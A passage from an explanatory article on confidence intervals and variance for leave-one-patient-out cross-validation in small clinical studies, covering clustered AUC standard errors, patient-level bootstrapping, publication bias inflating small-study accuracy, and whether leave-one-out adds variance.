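where $M_+$ and $M_-$ are the numbers of positive and negative records. $S_+$ and $S_-$ measure how much the patients' totals vary for each kind of record, and $S_\pm$ measures how the two totals vary together within a patient. If every patient has only one outcome, as with a diagnosis, $S_\pm$ is 0.

Cleveland Clinic's *ROC analysis of clustered data with R* applies the formula to two readers who judged 65 arteries from 36 patients, 29 of them diseased. For one reader, the three terms are 0.000045, 0.000062 and 0.000010, which gives a standard error of 0.011 for an AUC of 0.984. The difference between the two readers' AUCs has a standard error of 0.007, about half what it would be if the readers had judged different patients.

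The 95% interval for that reader runs from 0.963 to 1.005, although an AUC cannot exceed 1. Symmetric intervals are unreliable when the score is near its limit and there are few patients.

The formula suits a reader or a finished model that scores every record by the same rule. In LOPO, each patient's scores come from a different model, and the formula takes those scores as given. The R Documentation page *ci.pooled.cvAUC* describes a function for cross-validated AUCs with repeated measurements that accepts patient identifiers. According to O'Connell and Speiser, the variance formula behind this kind of interval also treats the fitted models as fixed, so it leaves out the same variance from training. Neither method corrects the downward bias of a pooled LOPO AUC, so if the estimate is too low, the interval is centred too low as well.

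### Refitting the models in every resample

To include the variation from training, the analyst has to resample the patients before running LOPO instead of after:

1. Draw 20 patients with replacement. On average, this gives about 13 different people.
2. Run the whole LOPO analysis on the drawn patients, including any tuning. Hold out all copies of a patient together, because otherwise the model would train on the patient it is tested on.
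3. Note the score, and repeat steps 1 and 2 many times.
4. Use the standard deviation of these scores as the standard error of the original LOPO score.

The average of the resampled scores is a poor estimate of performance, because each model trains on only about 12 different people instead of 19 and so usually predicts less well. The analyst should centre the interval on the score from the original analysis and use the resamples only for its width. That width is approximate, because models trained on duplicated patients may vary more than models trained on 19 different ones.

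With 1,000 resamples, the procedure takes about 13,000 fits if all settings are fixed in advance. With the nested search described earlier, which tries 12 combinations of settings, it takes about 780,000. This is feasible for a logistic regression but not for a large neural network.

O'Connell and Speiser describe a refinement by Cai and colleagues (2025), who bootstrap the whole procedure with random weights and then remove the variation caused by random splitting. This still requires thousands of model fits. O'Connell and Speiser also suggest simulating new datasets from an estimated population and running the full validation on each. This includes every source of variation, but the result is only as good as the population estimate, and 20 patients are a weak basis for that estimate.

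No resampling method can represent kinds of patient the study never recruited, such as people over 80 if none of the 20 patients is that old. All of these intervals also assume new patients from the same hospital, so they leave out the additional uncertainty of using the model at another hospital.

### How wide errors become overstatement

Uncertainty makes the average study overstate performance when researchers and journals favour high scores. Without that preference, uncertainty alone would not raise the average, because an uncertain score is as likely to be too low as too high.

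Suppose many teams study a problem where the true accuracy is 55% and guessing would give 50%. Assume that the standard error with 20 patients is 5 points, and that a team publishes only if its result is at least two standard errors above guessing.

| Patients | Standard error | Lowest published accuracy | Share of studies published | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 points | 60% | 16% | 62.6% |
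| 80 | 2.5 points | 55% | 50% | 57.0% |
| 500 | 1 point | 52% | 99.9% | 55.0% |

Every team in this example ran a valid analysis, but the model's advantage over guessing in the small published studies is more than double its true value. A reader comparing studies would also see lower accuracy in those with more patients.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, found that pattern in brain imaging. He combined several reviews of studies that predicted diagnoses such as autism, schizophrenia and Alzheimer's disease, and the typical reported accuracy was higher in small studies than in large ones. Studies of depression were an exception, but none of them was large. Selective reporting may explain the pattern, but large studies also often recruit more varied patients, who may be harder to classify. Varoquaux notes that few researchers have separated the two explanations by running the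 same analysis on both more and less varied groups. One study found that pooling data from many sites improved its prediction of autism.

The errors were large enough for selection to matter. Varoquaux trained a simple classifier with a true accuracy of about 75% on simulated data, and compared its cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. Combining these simulations with results on real brain images, he estimates that 90% of errors should fall within ±15 percentage points for 30 samples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. The median study in his collection of 642 had 89 samples. His figures are for independent samples, and he warns that errors can be larger when samples are correlated. For a LOPO study, the effective sample size is therefore a better guide to the likely error than the number of records.

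A public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans gave similar results. The organisers scored every entry on two separate test sets, of 30 and 28 people, and each entry's two scores commonly differed by up to 15 points. Varoquaux halves this difference to get the error of a single score, but the right divisor for independent errors of equal size is $\sqrt{2}$, which gives about ±11 points.

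The usual error bars, based on the spread of scores across folds, would have made the researchers' result look more certain than it was. In Varoquaux's simulations, these error bars were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019), a reanalysis of models that predict the biological activity of chemicals, adapted the simulations to AUC and also found the error bars too narrow.

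A single team can produce the same selection by trying several analyses. Varoquaux took one person's brain scans and swapped the labels in every other session, so that the true accuracy was 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. The highest was 57% with six sessions and 71% with four, because accuracy estimates are noisier with less data.

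### Does leaving out one patient make the score less stable?

Researchers disagree about whether leave-one-out itself adds to the uncertainty. In a debate published by Little and colleagues, Varoquaux says that analysts must avoid it. He argues that a test set with a single sample measures error poorly and that having many folds does not make up for this. He recommends repeatedly holding out 10% to 20% of the data. Little adds that leaving out one person at a time often gives a highly variable estimate, because people differ and studies recruit few of them. Baygin and colleagues still list high variance as a possible drawback of leave-one-out in their 2026 tutorial.

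O'Connell and Speiser prove nearly the opposite, that under stated conditions leave-one-out has the smallest variance of any k-fold scheme. They trace the two ways each observation affects the score, through its own test result and through the models it helps to train. In any k-fold scheme, all observations are tested equally often and used for training equally often, so the main part of the variance is the same for every number of folds. Training sets overlap more as the number of folds rises, but the total effect of the overlap on the score does not increase.

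The remaining, smaller part depends on which observations share a fold. Leave-one-out has none of this part because each fold holds only one observation.

The simplest case shows the size of the difference. Suppose each patient has one normally distributed outcome with variance $\sigma^2$, the model predicts the average of its training patients, and the score is the mean squared error. For $n$ patients in $K$ equal folds, the variance of the score is exactly

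$$\frac{2\sigma^4}{n^2}\left[n - K + \frac{K^4}{(K-1)^3}\right]$$

With 20 patients, this gives the following comparison.

| Folds | Variance relative to leave-one-out | Interval width relative to leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 20 (leave-one-out) | 1 | 1 |

Leave-one-out performs best, but its advantage over five or ten folds is negligible compared with an uncertainty of ±10 points. This is consistent with the simulation described earlier, where patient-wise 10-fold and LOPO agreed closely.

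The main condition is that the variance, averaged over all possible splits, does not rise as the training set grows. O'Connell and Speiser consider this normal for a well-behaved model but give examples where it fails. The proof also requires that the result depend mostly on individual observations rather than on particular combinations of them. A model that changes abruptly when one patient is removed from the training set may not meet that requirement. O'Connell and Speiser's smallest simulated dataset had 250 observations, so the theorem is a less reliable guide for an unstable model and 20 patients.

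In Varoquaux's simulations, error bars were slightly narrower for 50 random splits than for leave-one-out. His error bars measure the distance between the estimate and the classifier's accuracy on new data, while the theorem concerns only the variance of the estimate, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. He also says that changing the cross-validation scheme will not fix the large error bars.

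Little's objection to tiny test sets is correct for any score that has to be calculated within a fold, such as AUC. For this reason, O'Connell and Speiser exclude AUC from their result and give leave-pair-out the same role for AUC. The size of each test set matters much less for an average loss, because twenty folds of one patient and five folds of four both test the same 20 patients, with the same differences between people that concern Little.

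### What the theorem requires of repeated measurements

O'Connell and Speiser assume that observations are independent draws from one population, and leave dependent observations to future work. Thirty days of records from one patient violate this assumption if each day counts as an observation. The result can still apply if each observation consists of all of one patient's records and the score is the average of the patients' losses. The patients must then be independent of each other, and the fitting procedure must not depend on their order in the data.

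The assumption can still hold when patients have different numbers of records, because the number of records can vary at random from patient to patient, as age does. However, the score must give every patient equal weight. The theorem does not directly cover a record-weighted score, because that score divides by the total number of records, which depends on who was recruited.

The theorem also assumes that patients are weighted equally, which is not true of a record-weighted score when patients have different numbers of records. In the example with the 220-record patient, if the model tends to get all of a patient's records right or all of them wrong, the record-weighted score is only as precise as an average over 6.4 equally weighted patients. Changing the number of folds cannot recover the lost precision.

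The fitted model may also change sharply in the fold that leaves this patient out. The theorem's approximations are least reliable then, even for a patient-averaged score.

### What authors need to publish

A study can follow a reporting guideline and still not report an interval. The knee surgery study followed TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models that use machine learning, and published the completed checklist. But its main results table gives standard deviations across people, so readers have to work out the ±8 points themselves.

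Baygin and colleagues ask authors to state the independent unit, the number of cases in each class and how they combined the results. They say that "10-fold cross-validation" is not a sufficient description. For a LOPO study, readers also need the standard deviation of the patients' scores and an explanation of how any interval was calculated, including whether the models were refitted. A plot or table of every patient's score and record count takes little space with 20 patients, and it lets readers calculate a patient-level interval even if the paper doesn't report one.
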